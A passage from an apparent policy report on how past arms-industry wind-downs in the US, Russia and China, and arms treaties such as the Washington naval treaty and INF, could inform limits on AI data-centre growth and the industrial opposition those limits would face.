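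Habits from military contracting made the change harder. Suppose a part costs $100 to make and the Pentagon pays the contractor's costs plus a $10 fee. If the contractor learns to make the part for $80, the fee on its next contract may fall to about $8. A commercial firm selling the same part for $110 would keep the extra $20 until competitors caught up. Contractors therefore had less reason to learn to control costs, and many had overheads that would have ruined a commercial manufacturer.

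Defense contractors also had little experience of finding customers. The Pentagon told them in great detail what it wanted and paid for most of the research. A company that sells twenty aircraft to one buyer does not need the dealers, advertising or mass production required to sell twenty thousand refrigerators. Norm Augustine of Martin Marietta joked that the industry's record of conversion to civilian work was "unblemished by success".

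Investors gave defence executives another reason not to try civilian work. Wall Street analysts favoured companies that concentrated on one business, and the Pentagon was subsidising mergers. Powers and Markusen found that most defence firms involved in mergers and sales of divisions significantly outperformed the stock market in the first seven years of the 1990s. Buying a rival brought in its military contracts immediately, while a new civilian product might take years to earn anything.

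Hughes was an exception and moved successfully into a civilian market. With the backing of its owner, General Motors, it used its experience with satellites to launch the television service DirecTV in 1994. Its missile factories did not move into civilian work, and its defence business merged with Raytheon in 1997.

### Smaller suppliers

Smaller suppliers had more reason to look for civilian customers, because they could rarely afford to buy a rival. A machine shop that made aircraft parts could also make parts for medical equipment without redesigning its whole business. The Labor Department's experiment included nine projects to prevent layoffs at 88 firms, most of them small or medium-sized suppliers.

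Twenty firms in Massachusetts received training grants, which they had to match with their own money. Some increased total sales while relying less on defence, and others kept sales steady. At the rest, both defence and total sales fell. In St Louis, some owners were still not convinced they needed to change. Visher and colleagues found that training worked best when a firm already had a plan for new products or markets and reorganised its work to fit.

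These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The Massachusetts project chose firms that already had plans, and some of those firms might have succeeded without help. A supplier can also diversify without saving many jobs if its civilian products need fewer workers.

### What displaced workers earned

Yolanda Kodrzycki (1995) followed about 5,000 workers who had lost defence jobs in Maine, Massachusetts and Vermont. Only 49% had found work through government assistance centres within eighteen months. Those who did had typically looked for eleven months. Half of them earned less than 82% of their old hourly wage, and more than one in five took an hourly pay cut of at least 40%.

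After eighteen months, 56% of workers under 35 had new jobs, compared with 31% of those aged 55 and over. The typical worker with a college degree recovered 93% of their old wage, while the typical worker with only a high-school education recovered 77%. These figures may understate how well workers did, because some people stopped using the centres after finding jobs on their own. New England was also coming out of a severe recession, and people who lost their jobs in 1992 found work faster than those who had lost them earlier.

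The median worker in the sample had earned $13.77 an hour, or about $27,500 a year. By a rough calculation, eleven months without pay would cost that worker about $25,000 before unemployment benefits, and an 18% pay cut would then cost about $5,000 a year. If the lower pay lasted ten years, the total loss would be about $75,000, three times what the Pentagon offered its own staff to leave.

However, defence workers may not have needed their own programme. *Special government assistance to defense-dependent industry workers* used administrative records from California to compare laid-off aerospace workers with people who had made other durable goods, and found that their experiences were much the same. If so, the case for special help is that the government chose to cut their jobs, not that they had unusual difficulty finding new ones.

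### Whether retraining helped

The evidence for short retraining courses is weak. In *Training Programs for Displaced Workers* (1997), Kodrzycki reviewed several studies of laid-off workers from all industries. In Buffalo, New York, classroom training raised weekly earnings by $122 in a group from steel and car plants, but job-search help raised them by $134 and cost about a quarter as much. In Houston, men who could take courses gained $680 over a year, while men who received only job-search help gained $860. Many of the Houston men were petrochemical engineers, and the technical courses did not suit them.

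In a New Jersey experiment, unemployed people offered a bonus for finding work earned $936 more over a year than a comparison group, while those who could choose training earned only $345 more. The trainees may have started work later, but they had no advantage in the following six months either.

Longer courses did somewhat better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, each year of classes eventually raised men's earnings by 5–10%. But most people studied for less than a year, and the benefits to society barely covered the cost of the courses and the wages lost while studying. In Kodrzycki's study of Massachusetts, trainees were more likely to change to a new kind of work, but on average they earned no more than people who did not train.

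Retraining also could not replace experience that was valuable only in the old job. A later study, *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, examined people who lost jobs in Washington state during the recession that began in 2007. About 70% moved to employers that generally paid at least as well as their old ones, yet their own hourly wages fell substantially. Replacing part of the lost pay would probably help an older worker in that position more than a twelve-week course.

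Some of the better programmes started from the skills people already had. Around Groton, a project run with the unions found that local employers were short of skilled workers because many were retiring. It helped former submarine builders qualify for construction trades or take short courses in computer-controlled machining and fibre-optic installation. Local officials had first concentrated on tourism, and some shipyard workers ended up in low-paid jobs at a casino.

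### Towns after their bases closed

Most towns recovered better from base closures than they had feared. Before the Air Force left Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in 1993, an official study predicted 5,100 lost jobs and unemployment of nearly 20%, according to Amanda Maher. She credits good planning with preventing the worst. Myrtle Beach was also a popular seaside resort, which must have helped.

Government auditors reported in 2005 that new employers on closed military bases had replaced about 85% of the civilian jobs lost there in the first four rounds of closures. That figure excludes the troops who moved away and does not measure pay. In a 2001 study of county records, the economists Mark Hooker and Michael Knetter found that counties typically lost few jobs beyond those on the base, and that average income per person hardly changed. Troops take their pay with them when they leave, so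 a county's income and population fall together. They also do much of their shopping on base, so local shops lose less business than one might expect from the size of the payroll.

Remote places did worse. When Loring Air Force Base in Maine closed, about a fifth of the laid-off civilian workers left the county, where unemployment was around 10%. Kodrzycki found that Loring workers were less than half as likely to find a job in any given period as similar workers elsewhere, even after allowing for local unemployment.

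How a town reused the land also mattered. *Reinvesting Government* (2005) compared three former bases and found that handing the work to private companies on the same site created few civilian jobs and replaced little of the lost income. A public authority in Alexandria, Louisiana, did better. Three cases are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that plans like Clinton's for the Air Force depots offered towns less than they seemed to.

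The BRAC commission limited political influence over which bases closed, but in *The Political Economy of Military Base Redevelopment*, Reilly and Coyne (2025) argue that politics still affects what happens to the land afterward. The government rarely auctions it and often transfers it for a particular purpose, such as economic development or public services, so interest groups compete by lobbying instead of bidding. The blog Conversable Economist gives their example of Fort Ord in California, where the state opened a university campus although its existing campuses had room for the students it expected. The land seemed free because the state did not have to pay what another user might have offered.

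Neighbours, counties and state governments can also disagree for years about whether they want homes, factories or a nature reserve. In 2017 the government still had more than 70,000 acres to dispose of, about 19% of the land on closed bases. An auction would be quicker, but a developer might not provide the parks or cheap housing that a town wants, and polluted land might attract no bids.

Pollution delays the reuse of closed military bases even when everyone agrees on the plan. Bases often have fuel and solvents in the groundwater or unexploded shells on old firing ranges. Federal law generally requires the government to clean up land, or at least have a working treatment system in place, before it gives up ownership. Homes and schools need cleaner land than warehouses do, so a town may have to choose between waiting for the use it wants and accepting a less valuable one sooner. *Reconceiving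 Military Base Redevelopment* (2016) found that contamination, federal funding and the size of the county's economy helped explain what developers built.

### Fort Detrick

In November 1969 Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, whose main laboratories were at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In October 1971 he announced that the National Cancer Institute would take over many of the buildings. The cancer research centre opened in 1972 and still operates as a national laboratory.

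Many scientists at the time suspected that viruses caused a large share of human cancers, so the institute could use Fort Detrick's sealed rooms, built for dangerous microbes, and its animal facilities. Microbiologists could apply much of what they knew to the new work. The institute's budget was also growing, because Nixon and Congress had agreed to spend more on cancer. Fort Detrick therefore had a funded customer from the start, which most converted arms plants lacked.

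Nixon announced the cancer centre almost two years after ending the biological weapons programme, so it did not persuade anyone to give up the weapons. Military planners had found few uses for them, and he could stop the work by presidential order. The Army also kept a laboratory at Fort Detrick for research on defence against germ warfare, so the site retained some of the knowledge that a new weapons programme would need.

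### Whether conversion weakened opposition

In the United States, defense conversion mostly compensated people for losses they had already suffered. When Clinton announced his conversion plan, Congress had been cutting military procurement for eight years, and the Technology Reinvestment Project had not yet awarded a grant. Prime contractors preferred to merge and got subsidies for doing so, while most of their laid-off workers got standard unemployment benefits and help looking for jobs.

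The unions provide the best evidence that a more generous plan could have changed some minds. They had usually fought weapons cancellations, but in the early 1990s many joined peace groups to ask the government to move military money into civilian projects. Powers and Markusen report that the alliance was fragile and broke up in some places, especially once it became clear that much of the money saved would go towards reducing the deficit. Many union members looked to arms exports instead, since they had little reason to give up existing jobs at weapons plants for promised jobs building electric cars.

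Conversion may still have made the cuts last longer. People settled in new jobs have less reason to campaign for their old ones back, and a town with a university on its former base has little need for a garrison. The growing economy of the late 1990s probably contributed more to this conversion than the government's programmes did.

### What AI data centres could do instead

AI data centres differ from arms plants because much of their equipment already has civilian customers. The simplest conversion would be to switch from training new models to running existing ones for paying users. A company could do this without dismissing anyone or finding a new market. But it could also switch back within days, so the conversion would not make it difficult to restart training once a limit was in place.

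| Asset | Possible other use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips | Scientific computing, film effects, running existing models | Too little demand outside AI |
| Chips designed only for AI | Running existing models | Almost no other use |
| Grid connection and substation | Factories, batteries, ordinary data centres | Cannot move to where demand is |
| Building and cooling system | Cloud computing and storage | Costs more than simpler uses need |
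| New power station | Supplying homes and businesses | May be larger than the region needs |

Graphics chips can simulate weather or proteins, but the newest ones are built mainly for the low-precision arithmetic that AI needs, and many simulations need more precision. The amount of capacity is a bigger problem. A leading government supercomputer for science costs about $600 million, so the $720 billion that the four largest spenders expected to invest in 2026 would pay for about 1,200 of them. Governments and universities could use some of this capacity if it were cheap, but they could not pay enough to cover the companies' spending.

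A large grid connection would be easier to reuse, because other companies can wait years for a new one. In 2024, for example, the Bitcoin-mining company Core Scientific agreed to turn several sites over to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. CoreWeave could use the power supply and some of the buildings, but not the mining chips, which can do almost nothing except mine. If demand for AI fell, a manufacturer willing to move to these sites might want their grid connections.

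If data-centre construction slowed, electricians and pipefitters could work on power lines, homes or factories, as long as someone was paying for those projects. Software engineers have skills that many employers want, but they might take the same kind of pay cut as the New England defence workers, from much higher salaries. Researchers who specialise in training the largest models would have fewer jobs to move to, unless governments or companies paid them to work on safety or on scientific uses of existing models.

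Local tax revenue would be harder to replace. Virginia counties with many data centres tax the servers as well as the buildings, so a warehouse on the same land would bring in much less. Debt would be the hardest problem, because lenders expect to be repaid from the high rents that AI companies pay, and a weather service or film studio using the same chips would not pay enough to cover the repayments.

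## Winding down a rival's arms industry in the Soviet Union, Russia and China

A rival's arms makers can press to restart a race as hard as one's own. More people made their living from arms in the Soviet Union than in the United States. Estimates of the workforce in Soviet military factories and laboratories range from about 5 million to about 10 million, depending on how many civilian workers at the same plants they count. Western analysts usually put Soviet military spending at 15% of the economy or more, compared with less than 6% in the United States. Anthony (1994), in *The Future of the Defence Industries in Central and Eastern Europe*, doubts that any method used during the Cold War gave a clear picture.

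### Gorbachev's conversion plan

Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the arms industry to rescue the civilian economy. Defence plants already made nearly all Soviet televisions and refrigerators. In 1988 he gave the defence ministries more than 200 factories that built machinery for the food and clothing industries. That December he announced a cut of 500,000 troops, and a month later he said arms production would fall almost a fifth by 1991. Planners expected civilian goods to rise from about 40% of the defence ministries' output to more than 60% by 1995.

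Planners in Moscow chose the new products, and some missile and aircraft plants had to make goods they knew nothing about. The plants had been good at making weapons partly because the state gave them the best workers and materials. In *No Turning Back*, Gaddy (1996) points out that nobody had counted what these would have been worth elsewhere. The plants lost those workers and materials once workers could choose their jobs and suppliers could choose their customers. The conversion plan had barely started when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

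### The collapse of orders in 1992

The new Russian government freed most prices in January 1992 and cut its budget sharply. Spending on weapons fell by about 68% in a year, according to an interview with the deputy defence minister, Andrei Kokoshin, translated by the American government service JPRS (1993). American procurement took thirteen years to fall by the same proportion.

Production fell more slowly than orders for most weapons. Anthony gives both figures, comparing Russia in 1992 with the whole Soviet Union in 1991.

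| Weapon | Fall in the ministry's spending | Fall in number produced |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 97% | 33% |
| Artillery | 97% | 55% |
| Aircraft (production figure is for fighters) | 80% | 57% |
| Long-range nuclear missiles | 39–55% | 69% |

If the Soviet army had taken all 1,000 tanks built in 1991, a 97% cut would have left orders for about 30, but Russian factories built 675. Foreign customers took some, and part of the fall in spending reflects the loss of plants in Ukraine. But many factories kept producing without orders to keep their workers employed. Mehuron notes in *The Drop in Russian Arms Production* that managers sometimes decided this themselves and sometimes followed government instructions.

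A large arms plant was often a company town that provided housing, clinics and schools, so closing it would have shut down much of the town as well. Plant directors relied on old friendships to lend each other money and materials, and hoped the government would pay later. By August 1993 the defence ministry owed the industry about 600 billion roubles, or roughly $600 million. It had also capped weapons prices while energy costs rose sharply, so even a factory with orders could lose money. Some managers kept two sets of accounts and may have exaggerated their troubles to get subsidies. But the decline was real. Gaddy reports that arms output in 1995 was barely a ninth of its 1990 level and that the authorities had declared more than 200 defence enterprises and institutes insolvent.

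The industry's defenders did win a planned 10% increase in weapons orders. In late 1992 the industry minister, Alexander Titkin, argued for at least 263 billion roubles of orders for the following year. Yegor Gaidar, who led the government's economic reforms, allowed 160 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tough Conversion for Russia's Armsmakers*.

Civilian work did not make up for the lost military orders. Defence plants kept their civilian output fairly steady until 1993, but then it fell at least as fast as their arms production, partly because Russians preferred imported refrigerators and washing machines. A few smaller plants did better. Kuznetsov, in *The Military-Industrial Complex and Russian Development*, describes an electronics factory in Vyborg, with more than 4,000 workers, where military orders shrank from 85% of output to 5% in little over two years. It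 made components that civilian manufacturers could use, while a tank factory had no such market.

### Exports, unpaid scientists and the recovery

Foreign orders kept some of the best plants in the weapons business. China and India bought enough fighters to keep the aircraft factories at Komsomolsk and Irkutsk open through the 1990s. Russia earned $1.7 billion from arms exports in 1994. Gaddy calculated that even $4 billion a year would employ only about a fifth of the people who had once made weapons for Soviet customers abroad, so exports could save particular factories but not the industry. The exports were also awkward for the United States, because the collapse of Russia's arms industry was helping China, another rival, to modernise its air force.

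Weapons scientists could also sell what they knew. In 1992 Russian officials stopped several dozen missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they tried to leave for North Korea. The government often paid its nuclear laboratories and the guards at weapons sites months late. In a deliberate wind-down, it would have kept paying these people until they had other work. Russia could not afford to, and their poverty endangered other countries.

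Russia did little to reorganise the industry in those years. By April 1997 it had 62 financial-industrial groups, which were meant to join factories, banks and suppliers, but arms production dominated only ten of them, according to *Restructuring the Russian Defence Industry*. In the 2000s Vladimir Putin's government used oil money to place larger orders and merged many of the surviving firms into state corporations. In 2010 the government announced plans to spend around 20 trillion roubles on rearmament over ten years. By 2012 arms exports had reached about $15 billion a year. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, factories added shifts and hired hundreds of thousands of workers.

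The Russian cut was easily large and long enough to pass the test for a wind-down, since arms output stayed far below its Soviet level for more than two decades. But nobody had planned the collapse, and it left behind factories, designs and company towns that a richer government could revive. In 1996, Gaddy predicted that a stronger Russia would buy more arms. He also expected a free press and competitive elections to limit the increase, but Russia later lost both.

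### What Nunn-Lugar paid for

In November 1991 Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million of its own budget on transporting, guarding and destroying Soviet nuclear and chemical weapons. People usually call the programme Nunn-Lugar, after the senators who proposed it, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The programme started slowly. GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992) found the following July that officials had plenty of money but had not yet assigned most of it to specific projects.

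The rules required officials to use American technology and expertise where they could, especially from private companies. American engineering firms therefore managed many of the large projects, and American manufacturers supplied cranes and cutting machines. This gave some military contractors a reason to support disarmament and helped the programme's supporters answer colleagues who disliked foreign aid. Russian officials complained that much of the money meant for Russia never arrived. In the late 1990s the Pentagon began to pay Russian shipyards directly to cut up missile submarines, so yards that had lost their navy orders could earn dollars by scrapping the boats they used to build or repair.

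By 2013 the programme had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 land-based missiles, 155 bombers and 33 missile submarines. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all the nuclear weapons they had inherited. Arms treaties already required many of these cuts, so Nunn-Lugar did more to carry out disarmament than to persuade Moscow to accept it. It cost around $400 million a year in the 1990s, less than 0.2% of the Pentagon's budget.

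Paying contractors did not guarantee useful work. The United States spent almost $100 million on a plant to destroy Russian rocket fuel, and the contractors were paid even though Russia then used the fuel to launch satellites.

Some members of Congress wanted to withhold Nunn-Lugar aid unless Russia changed other policies, such as its arms sales. Opponents replied that Russia would turn down the aid and keep the weapons and policies. The final law for 1997 left out the conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2003), and in later years Congress approved almost everything the administration requested. But it barred the programme from paying for officers' housing and retraining, and later for factory conversion. Unlike cutting up missiles, helping Russian workers find new jobs had no American contractors behind it and no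 clear security benefit, although those workers were among the people most likely to want the old industry back.

### The uranium purchase

Thomas Neff, an American physicist, suggested in 1991 that the United States buy uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads and use it as fuel in power stations. In February 1993, the United States and Russia signed an agreement under which Russia would dilute, over twenty years, 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013), each country could monitor the other's part of the work.

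Weapons uranium is about 90% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while most reactor fuel is 4–5%. Russian plants made fuel by mixing each tonne of weapons uranium with about 29 tonnes of uranium containing much less uranium-235. Turning the fuel back into bomb material would have meant enriching it again, which takes a large plant and a lot of work.

Fuel buyers pay separately for natural uranium and for its enrichment, which is measured in separative work units. Timbie, who worked on the deal at the State Department, recalls that the negotiators settled the price of enrichment last, at $82.10 a unit. By 2000 Russia was supplying about 5.5 million units a year, which would have brought in about $450 million at that price.

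Payment for the natural uranium was harder to settle. American mining companies had complained about cheap Soviet uranium, and the United States had limited sales from Russia. Under the 1993 contract, Russia would therefore receive payment for the natural uranium only when someone used or sold it, or when the agreement ended. The American government then transferred its enrichment business to a new corporation, USEC, which had no use for the extra uranium. According to an interview published by the nuclear-fuel consultancy UxC, Russia would have had to wait until 2013 for about a third of its money. In 1999 the governments resolved the problem, and a group of Western companies agreed to buy uranium from Russia and sell it gradually.

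The price of enrichment caused another dispute in 2001. According to Nuclear Engineering International, American negotiators wanted a 15% cut, but the head of the Russian state exporter Tenex resisted, and the old contract expired before they agreed on a new one. From 2002 the price followed the market. Governments had made the original agreement, but the firms needed terms they could both accept for another decade.

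Those firms had strong reasons to settle. The agreement gave Tenex a large foreign market and USEC fuel to resell at a profit. Three more enrichment plants, in Tomsk, Krasnoyarsk and Irkutsk, later joined the work, according to the Arms Control Association, so more Russian regions earned money from disarmament. The fuel produced nearly 10% of American electricity over much of the agreement's life, according to Energy Department figures cited in The Moscow Times' *Uranium Shipment Signals End of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Deal*.

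The last shipment reached the United States in December 2013, on schedule. Interfax's *USEC makes final payment under HEU-LEU agreement with Russia* (2014) puts Russia's earnings at more than $13 billion, or about $650,000 for each warhead's worth of uranium. American power companies paid most of this through ordinary fuel purchases, so the deal, unlike Nunn-Lugar, did not need a new vote in Congress every year.

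The purchase hurt American miners and USEC's own ageing plants, which had to compete with Russian fuel. The last of those plants stopped enriching uranium in 2013. Russia kept hundreds of tonnes of weapons uranium, so it could still arm itself heavily. American power companies had grown used to Russian fuel, and USEC signed a further contract for deliveries until 2022, this time for uranium that had never been in a weapon. In 2024 Congress banned imports of Russian uranium because of the war in Ukraine, but allowed exceptions until 2028 because the United States could not replace all of it at once.

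### China's factories and the army's businesses

China began to convert its arms factories in the late 1970s, when Deng Xiaoping decided that a major war was unlikely and that the economy should come first. Changhong, which had made radar for military aircraft, became the country's largest television maker, and the gun maker Chang'an began making vans and cars. Civilian goods rose from less than a tenth of the arms industry's output to well over half by the early 1990s.

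Chinese factories had several advantages over Russian ones: conversion to civilian production took more than a decade, families were buying their first televisions and motorcycles, and tariffs kept out many foreign goods. Even so, many plants lost money, especially those Mao Zedong had put in remote mountains to protect them from bombing, and state banks kept lending to them. Conversion kept people employed, but it also preserved the capacity to rearm. Deng expected the civilian business to support the military side, and in shipbuilding it later did, when yards that had learned to build cargo ships for export helped China build a much larger navy.

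China's armed forces had their own businesses, separate from the arms industry. Deng kept the military budget low in the 1980s and let army units earn money from farms, hotels, mines and trading companies. By the 1990s they owned well over 10,000 enterprises, and some units used military ships and vehicles for smuggling. In July 1998 President Jiang Zemin ordered the army to leave business. Within months the army had transferred or closed thousands of companies, and the government raised the military budget to replace some of the lost income.

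Officers accepted this partly because they were compensated and many of the companies were losing money. They also kept some of the business, with army hospitals treating paying civilians and units renting out buildings until Xi Jinping had most such work shut down between 2015 and 2018. Jiang could impose a loss on one of the country's most powerful groups without a vote, but the full process still took twenty years.

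### Who in China would lose from an AI slowdown

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has the most obvious interest in continued growth. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Huawei can sell its entire output there. In September 2026 it postponed selling its newest AI systems abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could supply, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). DeepSeek alone reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026)). A mild slowdown might cost Huawei little at first. If customers wanted a third more chips than it could make, for example, demand could fall by a quarter before Huawei lost any sales.

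Huawei would lose from an agreement that gave China American chips in return for restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Chinese cloud companies would welcome those chips, but Huawei would lose much of its protected market. A concession that benefits one part of the Chinese industry could therefore turn another part against the agreement.

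China's cloud companies have started to take financial risks like those of their American rivals. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and all three had negative free cash flow for the first time on record. These figures, from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), exclude ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and the largest Chinese spender. The three companies' total was only about 25% of what Amazon alone spent in the following quarter. They also have large businesses in shopping, games and advertising, so they could survive a slowdown.

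Landlords would be more exposed. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of it. If it stopped taking new space, it would save money, but the companies that had built for it would still have their debts. State-owned telecoms carriers, which own about a third of national capacity, could pass their losses on to the government. The state also finances chipmaking through investment funds. The largest raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024, much of it from the finance ministry and state banks. Private investors might sell at the first sign of a slowdown, but Beijing can tell a state fund to accept losses or to go on building.

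Local governments face a choice closer to that of Russia's arms towns. Beijing encourages companies to put data centres in poorer inland regions with cheap power, and local officials compete for them because investment helps their careers and land sales have brought in less since the property slump. In Horinger, Inner Mongolia, developers demolished villages to make room for a data-centre district. Huawei's AI campus there has cost an estimated $6.4 billion so far, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). China already has many half-empty data centres and too few AI chips to fill them. The centres' owners have even more reason than Huawei to want the boom to continue, and they face few of the public protests that have blocked American projects.

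Horinger also illustrates how differently a limit could affect the two countries. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the site's power from satellite photographs of its cooling equipment, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They calculated that the site had the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes it one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about fourteen times as much capacity.

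If both countries capped each site at 500,000 H100-equivalents, SpaceX would have to switch off more than half of Colossus 2, while Huawei could make Horinger six times larger. If they froze all sites at their present size, SpaceX would lose only future growth, but China would have to accept a large and lasting disadvantage. Chinese chip makers and inland governments could tolerate the cap for years but would probably fight the freeze from the start.

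Beijing has imposed losses on technology companies before. In 2020 it stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before trading was due to begin. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent their use in cyberattacks. The draft would ban exports of some kinds of AI, including the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-controlled newspaper Global Times.

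The ministry's draft controls would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps, and would not cover technology that is already public (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). These exceptions protect much of what Alibaba and DeepSeek earn abroad. They may reflect lobbying, or only the government's own wish for Chinese AI to spread. The draft restricts who gets the technology but does nothing to slow its development in China.

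Chinese firms would find it harder than American firms to block a slowdown their country's leaders wanted, because they cannot win a vote in a legislature or fund opponents in an election. Their influence comes mainly from the growth and jobs they provide, and from officials who share their aims. But China's leaders could also order a restart without a vote, and landlords with empty buildings and local governments with debts would be eager to help.

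## Arms agreements that survived industrial opposition and those that did not

An agreement with a rival can make a wind-down last longer, because a government that wants to start again has to break or leave the agreement first, and its rival will probably respond. An agreement also gives the firms that lose work a single target to campaign against. An agreement counts here as having survived industrial opposition if its limit held for at least ten years while the firms or laboratories that stood to lose still had political power. If they had already closed or moved into other work, ten years without a challenge would prove little.

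### Battleships and cruisers between the wars

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan kept competing to build battleships. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they all stop. He offered to scrap 15 large American warships that were under construction or newly launched, and some older ones. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, this would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. The treaty of February 1922 limited the total tonnage of each country's battleships and stopped the construction of nearly all new ones for ten years.

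The negotiators made exceptions for ships that were almost finished. Japan refused to scrap the Mutsu, which had just entered service and which schoolchildren had helped to pay for. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the compromise was that Japan kept the Mutsu and scrapped more old ships, while the United States completed two battleships that were over 90% built. The treaty also let the United States turn two unfinished battle cruisers into aircraft carriers, so it scrapped 11 of the 15.

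Three private shipbuilders lost the most work, but each kept some. Newport News finished one of the spared battleships, New York Shipbuilding finished the other and built a carrier, and Bethlehem built the second carrier. The Navy also paid compensation for cancelled contracts. Other yards did worse, and Cramp, an old shipbuilder in Philadelphia, closed in 1927.

The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 1. Voters were tired of war and taxes, and Congress might have refused to pay for the ships anyway, so peace may have hurt the shipyards more than the treaty did. The limit on battleships held until the end of 1936, after Japan had given notice that it would leave. No American yard began a battleship between 1921 and 1937.

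The treaty limited the size of cruisers, a smaller type of warship, but not their number, so the navies built more of them. In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge called a conference in Geneva to limit their number too. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers, most of them small, to protect its trade routes. The United States had fewer overseas bases and wanted fewer, larger ships. The talks failed after six weeks.

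In 1929 the lobbyist William Shearer sued three shipbuilding companies for $257,655. Time's *National Affairs* reported his claim that he had spent a six-figure sum to "break up the Geneva Disarmament Conference" and that the companies had paid him only $25,000. The Senate investigated. The president of New York Shipbuilding testified that Shearer had received about $46,750, according to the Australian Press Association. He also said that shipbuilders had spent about three times as much, $143,000, seeking a 1928 law to support merchant shipping.

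The Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist* reported that Shearer told the senators no American delegate had wanted the talks to fail, and that he no longer claimed to have broken them up. He had reason to boast about his role when he was demanding payment, and to play it down under oath. The disagreement between the two navies is enough to explain the failure. Their governments settled it at a conference in London in 1930 and agreed to limit cruisers, with the Americans accepting 18 large ones, five fewer than Congress had authorised. But the scandal had discredited the shipbuilders by then, so the agreement does not prove that their lobbying was harmless in 1927.

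### Missiles and short-range nuclear weapons

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The US Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

The American companies that lost most from the INF Treaty were Martin Marietta, which made the Pershing II missile, and General Dynamics, which made a ground-launched cruise missile. The United States had already deployed all the Pershing II launchers it had planned for West Germany, so Martin Marietta had few orders left to lose. General Dynamics' missile was a version of the Navy's Tomahawk, which the company could keep making because the treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships. In the Soviet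 Union, the Votkinsk factory had to stop making the SS-20 but went on building a longer-range missile that looked similar, so American inspectors monitored the factory gate for 13 years to check which missiles came out.

The treaty lasted 31 years. The United States left in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Some American officials also wanted such missiles for use against China, which had never joined the treaty. Sixteen days after leaving, the United States fired a Tomahawk from land. The exemption for ship-launched missiles had made the treaty easier for a contractor to accept, but it also kept the Tomahawk in production, so the United States could quickly return to ground-launched missiles.

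In September 1991, when the Soviet Union was close to collapse, George H. W. Bush announced nuclear cuts without waiting for a treaty. The United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, more than 2,000 in all, and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. Gorbachev replied with similar promises eight days later. Congress did not vote on the main withdrawals, so their opponents had even less chance to organise than defenders of military bases had under BRAC.

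Few people wanted to organise against withdrawing the Army's nuclear weapons. The United States had already built them, and many Army officers were glad to stop guarding them. The Army still has no nuclear weapons 35 years later, but the American and Russian promises came with no inspections, and the United States has accused Russia of not keeping all of its promises. The naval withdrawal is also being reversed. The Navy retired its last nuclear cruise missiles in the early 2010s, but Donald Trump proposed a new one in 2018. Joe Biden tried to cancel it, but Congress funded it anyway.

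### Chemical weapons and the firms that destroyed them

The United States made few chemical weapons after 1969. Reagan restarted production in 1987, but it stalled in 1990, when two chemical companies refused to sell the Army an ingredient for nerve gas. Chemical companies earned far more from pesticides, plastics and medicines than they could have from weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join. This restriction gave chemical companies a reason to support the convention. The industry's trade association estimated that American firms could lose up to $600 million of exports a year if the Senate rejected the treaty, and it lobbied for approval. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

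Destroying the old weapons became a large industry. Congress first ordered the Army to destroy most of them in 1985, when officials expected the work to cost about $1.7 billion and finish in 1994. Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last rocket in July 2023, at a total cost of around $40 billion for the whole program. People living near the stockpiles objected to incinerators, and some succeeded in getting a different method used. Congress also banned the Army from moving the weapons across state lines, so contractors had to build separate plants at eight sites on the mainland.

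Contractors whose costs the government reimburses can earn more if a project takes longer. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because leaking weapons, lawsuits and safety rules also caused long delays. Unlike many weapons programmes, the destruction programme eventually ended, because the plants had a fixed stock to destroy and no work after that. The original law also required the Army to dismantle the plants.

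The ban has held for well over a decade, but the companies that could have made the weapons had little interest in making them. It is therefore better evidence of how to win an industry's support than of how to overcome its opposition.

### How the nuclear laboratories accepted an end to testing

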